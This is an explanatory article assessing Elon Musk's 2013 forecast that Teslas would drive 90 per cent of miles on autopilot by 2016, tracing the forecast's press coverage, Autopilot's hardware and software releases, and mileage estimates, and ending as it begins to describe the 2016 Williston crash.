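# Elon Musk's 2013 forecast that Teslas would drive 90 per cent of miles on autopilot by 2016

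## What Musk said in 2013 and what it could mean

In September 2013 Elon Musk, chief executive of the American electric-car maker Tesla, forecast that within three years the company's cars would be able to drive 90 per cent of miles on autopilot. By autopilot he meant a system that the driver switches on and off, as a pilot does in an aeroplane. Tesla then had only one model on sale, the Model S saloon, and expected to sell about 21,000 that year. The product Tesla now calls Autopilot did not yet exist; the company announced it in October 2014. Musk has made many forecasts about self-driving cars that include a date, and this is among the earliest. Whether it came true depends on what Teslas could do by the autumn of 2016 and on what he meant by "90 per cent of miles", which is not obvious.

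Musk made the forecast in an interview with Richard Waters and Henry Foy, which the Financial Times published on 17 September 2013 as *Tesla moves ahead from Google in race to build self-driving cars*. He said the company "should be able to do 90 per cent of miles driven" and gave it three years, which puts the deadline at 17 September 2016. He gave almost no details beyond calling the work "internal development", meaning that Tesla was not buying the technology from a supplier. Straight after that he added, "It's not speculation", so he may have been vouching for the existence of the project and not for the date.

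He was far more cautious about cars that need no driver. He said full autonomy was "a bridge too far" because the last few per cent were "incredibly hard" to get. Waters and Foy wrote that Tesla planned a form of "auto-pilot" that drivers could turn on in most situations. In that sentence they put only "auto-pilot" in quotation marks. "In most situations" is their paraphrase, although it is one of the better clues to what the 90 per cent was a percentage of.

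Tesla was also advertising for an engineer to work on the car's decision-making and its "lateral and longitudinal control" (steering and speed). The advertisement referred to "Tesla's effort to pioneer fully automated driving", which is hard to reconcile with what Musk said about full autonomy in the same article. Engadget's *Tesla's 'autopilot' car project targets 90 percent of miles driven* (2013) gave the job title as Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Controls Engineer, which suggests driver assistance rather than full automation. Both the phrase and the title come from recruitment copy, which is weak evidence of an engineering plan.

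On 18 September Musk posted three messages on Twitter, which Engadget reproduced. He wrote of an "intense effort" to develop a practical autopilot for the Model S, asked engineers to apply and said that the team would report directly to him. In the third message he listed the hardware as tiny cameras covering all directions, plus radar, and "prob not lidar" (lidar measures distances with laser light). Since the Model S was already on sale, he seems to have meant customers' cars, not a research prototype. He was still recruiting people to build the system, so the three-year estimate cannot have rested on much of a track record.

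Four months earlier he had sounded much less committed. "I like the word autopilot more than I like the word self-driving," he told Bloomberg in early May, in an interview that Newsday carried. To him, "self-driving" suggested a car that might do something its owner did not want. He thought the roof-mounted lidar on Google's experimental cars was too expensive, and preferred cameras with software that could interpret the images. He wrote in an e-mail to Bloomberg that Tesla would most likely develop its own system, though a joint project with Google was possible. He also said "We're not focused on autopilot right now", because electric cars mattered more. On 7 May he tweeted that his comments were "just off-the-cuff", and Jalopnik added the tweet to its story, *Elon Musk Wants Google 'Autopilot' Technology For Tesla* (2013).

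Bloomberg's September story, which the Malay Mail printed on the 20th, is about the hiring tweets and reuses the May remarks on the word "autopilot". It gives neither the 90 per cent figure nor a deadline for Tesla. The Financial Times interview is therefore the only source for the figure, though there is little reason to doubt that Musk said it. Dawn's *Tesla enters race to build self-driving car* (2013), a copy of the Reuters story, reports that a Tesla spokesperson confirmed his comments to Reuters. However, the story attaches that confirmation to his remark about in-house development, not to the figure.

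### How the claim changed in the retelling

Most people will have read the forecast second-hand, in versions that differ from the original in ways that affect how to score it. Carroll (2013), writing for Reuters on the evening of the interview, reported that the driver would be able to hand over "90 percent of the control of the car" to its computer. Musk's forecast was about a share of miles, which anyone can measure with an odometer, whereas control has no unit. Cruise control, for example, works the pedals and leaves the steering to the driver, and nobody can say whether that is 50 per cent of the control or 30. On the Reuters wording, a car could meet the forecast by doing nine tenths of the work on every road while the driver constantly did the rest. On Musk's wording, the car has to do the driving for nine miles in ten and can leave the tenth entirely to the driver.

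Other news outlets repeated the Reuters wording with changes. *Tesla Motors Announces Plan For Automated Driving* (Chang, 2013), on ABC News, referred to 90 per cent of "the car's controls". Digital Trends' *A self-reliant EV?* referred to 90 per cent of "the driving duties", and its headline gave the deadline as the end of 2016, more than three months later than Musk's own.

Other outlets dropped the qualification. Autocar's headline was *Tesla plans driverless cars within three years*, though the article correctly repeated the 90 per cent of miles. Green Car Reports wrote that Tesla "will build a self-driving car within three years", replacing Musk's "should be able to" with "will". *Tesla Gives Itself Three Years To Develop an Autonomous Vehicle* (Olivier, 2013) probably distorted the forecast most. It said Tesla had promised a car that could drive "free from human assistance", which is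 nearly the opposite of Musk's "a bridge too far".

Some reporters were more careful. The Detroit Bureau quoted the sentence and took it to mean that Musk did not think the technology was ready for a car that could handle all roads. Ackerman, in *Tesla Working Towards 90 Percent Autonomous Car Within Three Years*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, also quoted it accurately, but described it as "90 percent autonomy" and supposed that getting from 90 to 95 per cent might take as much effort as getting to 90 had. His supposition fits Musk's remark about the last few per cent, but his description turns a share of miles into a degree of autonomy, and a car can be highly autonomous on a small number of roads. Musk's forecast should be judged by what he said rather than by the headlines.

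### The dates that other companies gave

Musk's three-year timeline was aggressive compared with other forecasts. Early in 2013, Anthony Levandowski, who managed Google's self-driving car project, told a meeting of automotive engineers that Google expected to release its technology "in the next five years", in a form still to be decided (TechRadar, *Google wants some form of self-driving cars on roads by 2018*). On 27 August Nissan (2013) announced that it would have several commercially viable "Autonomous Drive" vehicles ready by 2020 and aimed to offer the technology across its range within two vehicle generations. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, also named 2020. Reuters cited analysts who expected self-driving cars to take 10 to 15 years.

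These dates are for different kinds of self-driving. According to Arab News' *Daimler aims to launch self-driving car by 2020* (2013), Daimler's development chief, Thomas Weber, was talking about a car that could cruise on a motorway or creep through a traffic jam while its driver relaxed. It would hand back control when it met traffic lights or pedestrians. He expected autonomy to arrive "in stages". The German parts supplier Continental, according to the same article, was aiming for cars that drove themselves at up to 30 km/h by 2016 and 60 km/h by 2020. Musk's forecast of 90 per cent of all miles by 2016 looks extraordinary next to Continental's target for that year, which amounts to traffic-jam speed.

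But the comparison only holds if Musk meant what Weber meant. Daimler's top saloon, the S-Class, could already keep its distance from the car in front in stop-and-go traffic, with the driver in charge. If Musk meant a better version of that, he was forecasting something easier for an earlier date, and was not four years ahead of Daimler in any useful sense. The comparison therefore depends largely on whether he meant that the driver could look away.

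### Who has to watch the road

Engineers and regulators already had terms for this distinction when Musk spoke. In May 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, defined five levels of automation, from 0 to 4, in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. At Level 2 the car controls at least two primary functions together, such as staying in its lane and keeping its distance. The driver may take hands off the wheel and foot off the pedals but must keep monitoring the road, because the system can give up control "with no advance warning". At Level 3 the car does all the safety-critical driving under certain conditions, and the driver need not watch constantly. The car must detect when it is reaching its limits and give the driver enough time to take over comfortably. At Level 4 the car drives the entire trip,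 and the driver is never expected to take over.

SAE International, the engineers' standards body, issued its own scale in January 2014. It has six levels, from 0 to 5, and the most important line falls in the same place. A human monitors the surroundings up to Level 2, and the system does so from Level 3 upwards, according to the summary in SAE International's *Automated Driving*. *Driver assistance* here means driving below that line, where the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches and remains responsible. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms on the website NewlyPossible.org, describes this side of the line as follows: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". *Unsupervised driving* means driving above the line, where no human has to watch.

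Musk's phrase "a bridge too far" rules out full autonomy, the top level of either scale, but leaves open whether the driver would have to keep watching the road. A car that drives itself on most roads while its owner reads, and returns control on the rest, falls short of full autonomy, and so does a car that needs constant supervision. The comparison with an aeroplane suggests that a human stays in charge, but doesn't establish how closely that human has to pay attention.

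In *A Tesla self-driving car?* (2013), a blog post written in the days after the interview, Brad Templeton took the 90 per cent to mean that the car "does highway driving", but asked which kind of system Musk had in mind. It could be one like the "super cruise" that Cadillac was developing, which required an alert driver. Templeton thought a system of that kind would be "nice, but not a revolution". Or it could be a "much harder" one that let the driver do something else, like read. He was fairly sure that Musk did not mean a car that could run empty.

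### Three things the 90 per cent could count

Even with the question of supervision settled, "miles driven" needs a numerator. Three are plausible, each divided by all the miles that the cars travel:

- The *engaged share* counts the miles that drivers actually travel with the system switched on.
- The *available share* counts the miles on which they could switch it on and it would work as intended.
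- The *unsupervised share* counts the miles that the car could drive with nobody watching.

Suppose a Tesla covers 1,000 miles in a month, 600 of them on highways that its system can handle. The driver switches the system on for 450 of those miles and has to watch the road throughout. The available share is then 60 per cent, the engaged share 45 per cent and the unsupervised share zero.

The unsupervised share cannot exceed the available share, because a car that can manage a road alone can also manage it with someone watching. The engaged share is usually lower than the available share, because people sometimes prefer to drive. Templeton thought this would be truer of Teslas than of almost any other car, since they were "hugely fun to drive". But the engaged share can exceed the available share if drivers switch the system on outside the conditions its makers designed it for. Engineers call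 those conditions the feature's *operational design domain*, which might be freeway traffic jams or one neighbourhood in good weather.

Musk's words fit the available share best. "Able to do" describes a capability, such as being available for drivers to turn on in most situations, and the "last few per cent" makes sense as the roads and conditions that the system cannot handle. His restatement a year later that "90 percent of your miles can be on auto", quoted in Ackerman's *Musk Promises 90% Autopilot for Teslas in 2015, Doesn't Say How* (2014), is clearer still, if it can be used to interpret the original. A car can log the engaged share, but that share depends on owners' habits, which would be an odd thing for a manufacturer to forecast. The wording of the job advertisement supports the unsupervised share, as does the opening of the Financial Times article, where Waters and Foy wrote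 of "robot cars" taking over most of the driving. Musk's dislike of the term "self-driving" counts against this reading, but it remains possible, and most of the headlines encouraged it.

Musk did not say whose miles he meant, either. The available share depends on where someone drives as much as on the car. The same system might cover nearly all the miles of a long-distance highway commuter and very few of someone who never leaves the city. This makes Templeton's interpretation harder to accept, because highway driving makes up 90 per cent of miles only for people who hardly use other roads. Either Musk expected the system to handle many ordinary streets, or he had an unusual driver in mind, or he used 90 as a round number for "most".

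### Miles covered and miles between failures

None of the three shares measures how often the system makes mistakes while it is driving. Two cars might each be able to use autopilot on 90 per cent of their miles, but one makes a mistake that its driver has to correct every 10 miles and the other every 10,000. They would have the same engaged share if their owners used them alike, and a generous tester might give them the same available share, even though the second car is much more reliable. NHTSA distinguished the two properties in 2013, when it listed both the "availability and reliability" of a system among the factors that would decide whether drivers accepted it.

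The usual measure of reliability is the distance between interventions. In October 2024 Musk wrote that Tesla's later system would "soon" exceed 10,000 miles between critical interventions, which he called a year of driving for most people. Fortune (2024) contrasted this with independent data, which it described as only semi-reliable, suggesting that a driver had to step in about every 125 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year with the system on for 9,000 of them reaches 90 per cent at either rate, but would intervene roughly once a year at the first and 72 times at the second.

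The consequences of an error depend on whether anyone is watching. An attentive driver who catches an error every hundred miles or so may find the system tiresome and still use it for most journeys. If nobody is watching, the same error can cause a crash. The unsupervised share therefore implies a demanding standard of reliability. The available share has a vaguer standard, that the system "work as intended", and the engaged share requires only as much reliability as the owner needs to keep using it.

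Musk attached no probability to his forecast. "Should be able to" expresses an expectation stronger than "might" and weaker than "will", and people use it both for things they think likely and for things they think nearly certain. A miss counts much more against a forecaster who was 95 per cent sure than against one who was 60 per cent sure.

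## How Tesla built and released Autopilot, 2014 to 2016

Musk returned to the subject three times in 2014, before Tesla had released anything that steered a car. He first did so at the annual shareholder meeting, which a transcript on the electric-car website Electrek (2014) dates to 3 June. He said he was confident that "in less than a year" drivers would go from highway on-ramp to highway exit "without touching any controls". The next day, a member of the Tesla Motors Club forum posted the sentence in a thread called *Model X self driving on freeways*, surprised that nobody else seemed excited by it. The promise is narrower than the 2013 forecast, since it covers only highways, and much easier to check, since anyone in the car can see whether the driver touches the controls.

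In September he told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that full autopilot technology would appear in a "five- or six-year time frame", which means 2019 or 2020. He said some parts would come sooner, in the cheaper Model 3 that Tesla planned to launch in about three years. The Christian Science Monitor's headline, *Tesla will have self-driving cars in three years, Elon Musk says*, conflated the two timelines, much as other headlines had done in 2013.

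In the third remark, to CNNMoney, Musk returned to the 90 per cent figure. He said a Tesla "next year" would "probably be 90 percent capable of autopilot", and added "For sure highway travel", according to Engadget's *Tesla CEO promises a self-driving model for next year* (2014), which carried the interview on 2 October. This brought the deadline forward from September 2016 to the end of 2015 at the latest. The word "probably" is also the closest he came to attaching a probability to the figure. Taken literally, he was sure about highways but thought 90 per cent only probable, so the figure must have included some other roads, though this may read too much into an offhand answer.

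In IEEE Spectrum, Ackerman was not persuaded by Musk's October remark. He could not tell whether Musk meant 90 per cent of the time on any road, or every highway plus a smaller share of other driving. Even highways would be difficult, he argued. On a well-marked road, by day and in good weather, a car could manage with adaptive cruise control and a lane-tracking camera, both of which carmakers already sold. At night, in bad weather or where the paint had faded, the camera would work badly or not at all, and roadworks and accidents would cause it problems too. If those cases made up the remaining 10 per cent, the car would have to return control to a human who might have fallen asleep, and it could not force anyone to take over instantly. Ackerman asked whether it would pull over or keep driving as well as it could.

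Ackerman's point about handing back control is serious for a car whose driver may look away. It matters less for the kind Tesla built, whose driver has to watch the road all the time. Tesla's problem was instead how to keep drivers attentive in a car that mostly steered itself well.

### One camera and a bought-in chip

Tesla announced Autopilot on 9 October 2014, a week after the CNNMoney interview. According to Reuters' *Tesla introduces all-wheel drive electric Model S with autopilot features* (2014), Musk said that the cars coming off the production line already had the hardware, but cautioned that the system was not fully autonomous and would not let a driver fall asleep at the wheel. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reported that he had chosen the name, which recalls the autopilot in aeroplanes, to keep people from thinking the system was fully autonomous.

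Tesla planned to install sensors first and write most of the software afterwards. Sterling Anderson, its director of Autopilot programmes, described the plan at a conference in May 2016, which Vanian (2016) covered for Fortune in *How Tesla Is Rolling Out Self-Driving Cars*. Tesla "quietly" put the equipment into the Model S, collected data from customers' driving and added functions through software updates over the next 18 months. "We were behind the curve," Anderson said of Tesla's starting position. That fits with Musk's tweets of September 2013, when he was still looking for engineers.

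The equipment, usually called Hardware 1, consisted of a forward radar, a forward camera, 12 ultrasonic sensors and electrically controlled brakes. The ultrasonic sensors covered every direction but reached only 16 feet (about 5 metres), according to the announcement, which Electrek reprinted. Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017) describes the camera, radar and processor. The single one-megapixel, black-and-white camera was near the rear-view mirror. The radar, made by the German supplier Bosch, sat behind the front grille and covered a fan-shaped area up to 525 feet (160 metres) ahead in ideal conditions. A processor from the Israeli company Mobileye identified objects in the camera's images and combined them with the radar data.

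This was much less than Musk had described in 2013. The car used radar and no lidar, as he had predicted, but it had one forward-facing camera instead of tiny cameras covering all directions. "Internal development" also needs qualifying. Musk had told Nikkei that Tesla would develop the system and its software and buy sensors and subcomponents from others. But Mobileye's chip was more than a subcomponent, because it identified what was in the camera's picture, which is arguably the hardest part of the job. Tesla's own work was more in combining the parts and writing the software that controlled the car.

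### From lane markings to steering

Autopilot combined two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's name for adaptive cruise control, managed the speed, and Autosteer kept the car in its lane. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the regulator's report on its Autopilot investigation, explains that the cruise control used the camera and radar to detect any vehicle ahead in the same lane. If the lane was clear, the car held the speed the driver had set. Behind a slower vehicle, it reduced power, and braked if necessary, to keep the gap the driver had chosen.

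That gap is measured in time, so its length depends on the car's speed. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second, so a two-second gap is 58 metres, and at half that speed it is 29 metres. When the vehicle in front slows down and the gap shrinks below its target, the computer slows the car until the gap returns to its target. When the vehicle in front leaves the lane, the car accelerates back to its set speed.

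Autosteer used the lane markings to work out where the car was in its lane, then steered it back towards the middle. It could also use the vehicle directly in front as a guide. Autosteer worked only with the cruise control switched on, and the two together made Autopilot a Level 2 system, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which examined the system after a fatal crash near Williston, Florida.

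None of this helped at a junction, where lane markings often stop and the vehicle in front may be turning off. The cruise control slowed for vehicles ahead but not for red lights, so on an empty road it would have held its speed through one. Musk had said at the launch that the car's image recognition could pick out stop signs and pedestrians, but none of the functions that the NTSB lists for the 2015 Model S would stop the car at a sign or a light.

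The sensors were also badly placed for watching cross traffic. A car approaching from the side at 30 mph covers 16 feet in less than four tenths of a second, and the camera and radar covered only the road ahead. Mobileye's chip recognised vehicles by comparing them with a large collection of images of vehicles' rear ends. This worked for following traffic but not for noticing a lorry side-on. Tesla was no worse than its competitors here. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers, and none had designed automatic brakes for crossing traffic in any car up to the 2016 model year.

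Junctions did not by themselves rule out reaching 90 per cent with Hardware 1. They take up little of the distance on most journeys, and a driver could have handled them and left the stretches in between to Autopilot. The obstacle was that ordinary streets also have cyclists, pedestrians and missing lane markings, and Tesla told owners not to use Autopilot on those streets.

### Automatic steering arrives

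Tesla released adaptive cruise control first, which left all the steering to the driver. Musk's one-year deadline for on-ramp-to-exit driving, set at the shareholder meeting, passed in June 2015 with customers' cars still unable to steer themselves. That month he said that a select few beta testers would get automatic steering by the end of June, according to the International Business Times. Electrek complained in *First Look at Tesla’s v7.0 software update with Autopilot* that Tesla had been advertising Autopilot since the launch while owners had only a fraction of its features.

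Automatic steering reached customers with software version 7.0 on 15 October 2015. Fehrenbacher (2015) wrote in *These are Tesla's new autopilot features* that Teslas could now steer themselves, change lanes on highways and parallel park. The driver had to start each lane change with the turn signal, and the car moved over when the next lane was clear. Kennedy, in *Tesla Model S cars can now drive and park themselves*, quotes Tesla's instruction that drivers "must keep their hands on the steering wheel". The release was still the largest single step towards the forecast, because Tesla owners previously had nothing that deserved the name autopilot.

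Tesla was not clear enough about where owners could use Autosteer. Drivers could switch it on whenever the cruise control was on and the system detected lane markings. The cruise control itself needed a speed above 18 mph or a vehicle in front. The owner's manual was much stricter, restricting Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads" in one place and to highways accessed by entry and exit ramps in another. Tesla gave NHTSA a third description, highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings. The software enforced none of these limits. Many American roads have both a divider and junctions, so the definitions cover different numbers of miles.

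The deadline in Musk's October 2014 version of the forecast fell ten or eleven weeks after this release. The part he had been sure of, highway travel, had more or less come true, but only on well-marked highways and with the driver still watching.

### The limits of January 2016

Critics thought Tesla had released the system too early, and Musk himself had called it a beta version. Reuters' *Tesla Puts Curbs on Hands-Free Cars* (2016) reported new limits that the company announced on 10 January 2016. On residential roads and roads without a centre divider, cars using Autosteer would no longer go more than 5 mph over the speed limit. The European edition of Tesla's *Model S Software Release Notes v7.1* (2016) gave the margin as 10 km/h and added that the car would slow down by itself when it entered such a road.

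On the roads Tesla called "restricted", the change limited only Autopilot's speed. A driver on an undivided country road with a 60 mph limit could still use Autopilot at 65 mph. The change therefore did little to limit which roads people could use the system on, even though the manual said it was unsuitable for some of them.

Version 7.1 also improved how Autosteer passed highway exits and followed faded lane markings. Faded markings had been one of Ackerman's examples, although Tesla did not say how faded they could be. Another new function, Summon, let an owner standing outside the car move it in or out of a parking place. Autoblog (2016) noted that this was the first time Tesla had allowed customers' cars to move with nobody inside. Tesla told owners to use Summon only on private property, and it added almost nothing to their mileage.

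The car detected whether the driver was holding the steering wheel by measuring the turning force that hands apply to it. Under version 7.1, above 45 mph, a message appeared after the driver had let go for one to five minutes, depending on conditions. At 45 mph or less, the car gave no warning unless it took a sharp enough bend. If the driver ignored the message, the car sounded a chime and then a louder one, then slowed to a stop in its lane and turned on its hazard lights. Touching the wheel reset the sequence, and there was no limit on how many times a driver could do this.

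Tesla's answer to Ackerman's question about the sleeping driver was, in effect, to stop the car in its lane, which was not a very good answer. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, wrote in a statement attached to its 2017 report that stopping in a traffic lane on a fast road greatly increases the likelihood of a serious collision. The full board objected to using touches on the wheel to check on the driver, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

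### The break with Mobileye

Tesla and Mobileye ended their partnership in July 2016 and argued publicly about the reason in September. Mobileye said that before Autopilot's release it had warned Tesla not to let drivers use the system with their hands off the wheel, and that Tesla had ignored it. Tesla said this was inaccurate and that Mobileye was reacting to Tesla's plans for its own vision system. Both accounts appear in the Associated Press's *US ends probe of Tesla fatal crash without seeking recall* (2017). NHTSA's investigators examined Mobileye's statements and found no defect in Autopilot, but this does not settle which company was right about the warning.

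The two stories are compatible, and each company had a commercial reason to prefer its own. Two months before the forecast's deadline, Tesla lost the supplier of the chip that interpreted the camera's images, and would have to do that work itself in future cars.

### Version 8.0 and the missed week

Tesla could still improve how Hardware 1 cars used their radar. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a blog post published on 11 September, announced that version 8.0 would treat the radar as a primary sensor. Until then the radar had only supplemented the camera, and automatic emergency braking had required both to detect an obstacle.

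Radar is prone to false alarms. Metal reflects it strongly, and a concave surface amplifies the reflection, so a discarded drinks can may look like a large obstacle. An overhead sign just beyond a rise can look like something standing in the road. Tesla's solution was to combine radar snapshots, taken ten times a second, into a three-dimensional picture and compare successive snapshots to see which objects were real. The cars would also record where drivers safely passed under signs and bridges, whether or not Autopilot was on. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla would add it to a list of objects not to brake for. Braking would begin gently and reach full force only when the system calculated a collision probability of about 99.99 per cent.

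Radar works through fog, rain and snow, so this partly answered Ackerman's objection about the weather. But it helped with braking and not with steering, because Autosteer still needed to find the painted lane markings, which radar does not detect.

According to the release notes reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, the car would also take a highway exit if the driver had the turn signal on, at first only in the United States. More than two years after the shareholder meeting, a driver could now stay on Autopilot from joining the highway to leaving it, but still had to use some controls.

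The other change was a penalty for inattention. A driver who ignored repeated warnings would lose Autosteer until the car was parked. According to the NTSB, Autosteer instead stayed off for an hour after three warnings, or until the driver restarted the car. Tesla also changed the timing of the warnings. Above 45 mph, on roads it considered suitable for Autopilot, the first warning came after three minutes without hands on the wheel if there was a vehicle ahead, and after two minutes if there was not. Between 8 and 45 mph, the first warning came after ten minutes.

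Musk's three years ended on 17 September 2016, and the NTSB dates the release of version 8.0 to 23 September. Customers' cars were therefore still running version 7.1 at the deadline, without the new radar processing, the exits or the lockout. The six-day gap should not affect how anyone scores the forecast, and version 8.0 did not make Autopilot usable on many more roads in any case.

### Hardware 2

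On 19 October 2016, a month after the deadline, Tesla announced that all its new cars were being built with the hardware for full self-driving, at a safety level "substantially greater than that of a human driver". The new system, Hardware 2, had eight cameras covering all sides of the car, with a range of up to 250 metres. It also had a forward radar, ultrasonic sensors with nearly twice the range of the old ones, and a computer more than 40 times as powerful as its predecessor. Tesla had developed its own neural network to process the sensor data. The car now roughly matched the one Musk had described in his tweets of September 2013.

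Musk said that the cars were capable of Level 5, the top of the SAE scale. *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech* (Fehrenbacher, 2016) reported that he conceded in the same call that it would take "some time" to validate the software and get regulators' approval. Nobody could test the claim about the hardware in 2016, because the software needed to use it did not exist. Musk also ruled out fitting the new equipment to existing owners' cars, according to WGBH's *Tesla has begun making all its new cars self-driving* (2016).

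At first, the new cars had fewer working driver-assistance features than the old ones. A new Model S delivered that November had eight cameras but no autopilot. It lacked automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control, all of which worked on Hardware 1. Tesla said it first had to calibrate the system over millions of miles of driving. Morris (2017) reported in *Tesla Rolls Out Autopilot Update to Next-Gen Vehicles* that the first Autopilot software for the new cars went out to 1,000 of them on 31 December, and that Musk planned to check for problems before sending it to the rest.

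## How much of the driving Teslas could do by late 2016

When Musk's three years ended in September 2016, every customer's Tesla that could steer itself was a Hardware 1 car, so whether the forecast came true depends on what Autopilot did in those cars. Their owners drove perhaps a quarter of their miles on Autopilot. Tesla intended it for highways that carried about a third of American driving, and it could drive no miles without someone watching. All three figures are far below 90 per cent. The numbers have weaknesses, though, and on at least one trip Autopilot did 90 per cent of the driving.

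### How much owners used Autopilot

Vanian reported that Anderson, Tesla's Autopilot director, told the conference in May 2016 that cars with Autopilot hardware had driven about 780 million miles since October 2014, including around 100 million with Autopilot on in the previous seven months. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an Autopilot share of 13 per cent.

This figure is too low, because no customer's car had Autosteer in the first of those years. Anderson also said that the equipped cars were driving 2.6 million miles a day. At that rate they would have driven 577 million miles in the 222 days since Autosteer's release, and 100 million is 17 per cent of that. The fleet was smaller in the autumn of 2015, so the real total was lower and the share driven with the system engaged was somewhat higher.

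The autumn figures are more useful because they allow a comparison between two dates after Autosteer's release. In September Musk told reporters that the fleet had driven "roughly" 200 million miles on Autopilot, according to Fox Business' *Tesla Motors, Inc. Autopilot Miles Are Soaring, Hitting "Roughly" 200 Million*. In October he put the figure at 222 million, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk says Tesla's Autopilot has driven 222 million miles*. By November, all cars with the first-generation hardware had driven a total of 1.3 billion miles, a figure Tesla confirmed for Electrek's *Tesla has now 1.3 billion miles of Autopilot data*. People drove most of those miles themselves. Tesla's cars also collected data with Autopilot off, in what BloombergNEF called "shadow mode".

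The equipped cars added 520 million miles between May and November. How many of those were on Autopilot depends on the November count, which Electrek could only estimate, at about 300 million. That would mean 200 million new Autopilot miles, or 38 per cent of the new driving. The estimate looks high next to the 222 million that Musk had given a month earlier. The count had risen from 130 million to 200 million in a little under two and a half months, or roughly a million miles a day. Another month at that pace would have brought it to about 250 million, and Autopilot's share of the miles driven since May to 29 per cent.

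Fridman, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), arrived at a slightly lower figure in *Tesla Vehicle Deliveries and Autopilot Mileage Statistics*. He estimated how many Autopilot-capable cars were on the road on each day since the launch, then divided the Autopilot miles that Tesla had reported by the total number of car-days. For November 2016 this gave 7.91 Autopilot miles per car per day. Teslas averaged 31.76 miles a day altogether, so Autopilot was engaged for 25 per cent of the miles driven.

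These percentages include cars whose owners had never paid to activate Autopilot. Owners who had it must have used it more than the average suggests, but not enough to make the forecast correct. If the average across all capable cars was 25 per cent, owners with Autopilot could have averaged 90 per cent only if about 28 per cent of the cars had it activated. Fridman gives no activation rate for 2016, but one that low seems unlikely for a feature that Tesla promoted so heavily.

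A bigger weakness is that all these estimates rely on Tesla's own count of Autopilot miles, which Musk gave in round numbers to reporters and on Twitter. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report the miles their customers drove with such systems on, because nobody could work out how safe the systems were without reliable mileage.

### The MIT volunteers

Without relying on Tesla, researchers at MIT measured the share of driving done with Autopilot engaged. For the *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2017) fitted cars with cameras pointing at the driver, the cabin and the road, and recorded GPS positions and data from the cars' electronics. They set no tasks or routes, because they wanted a record of ordinary driving.

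The drivers in the MIT study used Autopilot for 36 per cent of their miles, according to della Cava (2018), in *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*. This early result came from 34 owners, some of them couples, with 22 cars between them. They used Autopilot most at highway speeds and next most between 25 and 45 mph, which could mean traffic jams or ordinary streets. A later paper from the project, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, put the share at 34.8 per cent. Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, *MIT Study*, gave the total distance as 323,384 miles.

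These drivers were not typical. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer pointed out that the researchers had recruited owners through flyers, social networks and online forums, including one known for its devotion to Tesla. Other drivers borrowed MIT's own cars, after a background check and more training than an ordinary buyer gets. Niedermeyer was criticising the study's conclusions about safety, but his objection also applies to mileage, since people who volunteer for a study of Autopilot probably like using it. The data also run well past 2016 and so include later software. An estimate of a third is more likely to be too high than too low for the whole fleet in 2016.

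### How much driving was on suitable roads

Owners may have left Autopilot off on roads where it would have worked, so the low share of miles driven on Autopilot doesn't establish what share it could have driven. Musk's words are best read as a forecast of that second share. Tesla's manual said in one place that Autosteer was for highways with entry and exit ramps. The percentages below are based on the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) estimates of how far Americans drove on each type of road in 2016, from *Functional System Travel* (2020).

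| Type of road | Share of all miles | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Interstates, other freeways and expressways | 34% | 34% |
| Other principal arterials (main roads, usually with junctions) | 21% | 55% |
| Minor arterials | 17% | 73% |
| Major collectors (roads linking local streets to arterials) | 12% | 84% |
| Minor collectors | 2% | 86% |
| Local roads | 14% | 100% |

Suppose that Autopilot had worked perfectly on every mile in the first row. To reach 90 per cent of all miles it would also have had to handle this fraction of the rest:

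(0.90 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.85

To reach 90 per cent, the system would have had to do 85 per cent of the driving on roads with traffic lights, cyclists, driveways and parked cars. Even a system that could handle every road in the country except local ones would have reached only 86 per cent, so 90 per cent of all American miles has to include some driving on the streets where people live.

The 34 per cent is approximate. Some expressways have only partial control of access, and the table includes lorries, which probably spend more of their time on interstates than cars do. Both inflate the figure for Teslas on limited-access highways. But Tesla owners may have driven in different places from the average American. In California, Tesla's home state, interstates and other freeways carried 46 per cent of miles. A system that handled all of those would still have had to drive 81 per cent of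 the remaining miles to reach 90 per cent.

Faded lane markings and bad weather further limited the miles Autopilot could handle. The MIT group surveyed its Tesla owners in the autumn of 2016. *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, reports that 7 of the 13 who completed the questionnaire frequently used Autopilot in rain or snow, although the manual said those conditions impaired it. Only 6 had learned about the system from the manual. Thirteen volunteers from around Boston are a tiny sample, but their answers suggest that owners' views of when Autopilot was usable differed from Tesla's recommendations. A fair estimate is that Autopilot could handle somewhere around 30 per cent of driving nationwide.

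For some people the share was much higher. A commuter who lives 20 miles from work might drive a mile of streets at each end and 18 miles of freeway between. On a clear day, 90 per cent of that drive suits Autopilot. Over a working week the commuter covers 200 miles, 180 of them on the freeway. If errands and weekend trips add another 40 miles on ordinary streets, the available share for the week falls to 75 per cent, which is still fairly close to Musk's forecast.

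The software did not enforce the manual's limits, so drivers could use Autosteer outside them. If "able to do" meant only that the driver could turn the system on, the share in 2016 might have been well above half, because freeways and arterials together carry 73 per cent of American miles and most arterials presumably have the lane markings that Autosteer needed. But this definition drops the requirement that the system work as intended.

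### The Williston crash

Autopilot did 90 per cent of the driving on one trip that investigators reconstructed after the driver died in a crash. On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was travelling from Cedar Key, Florida, towards Ocala in a 2015 Model S. Near Williston, an oncoming lorry turned left across his path. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it, which sheared off the roof.

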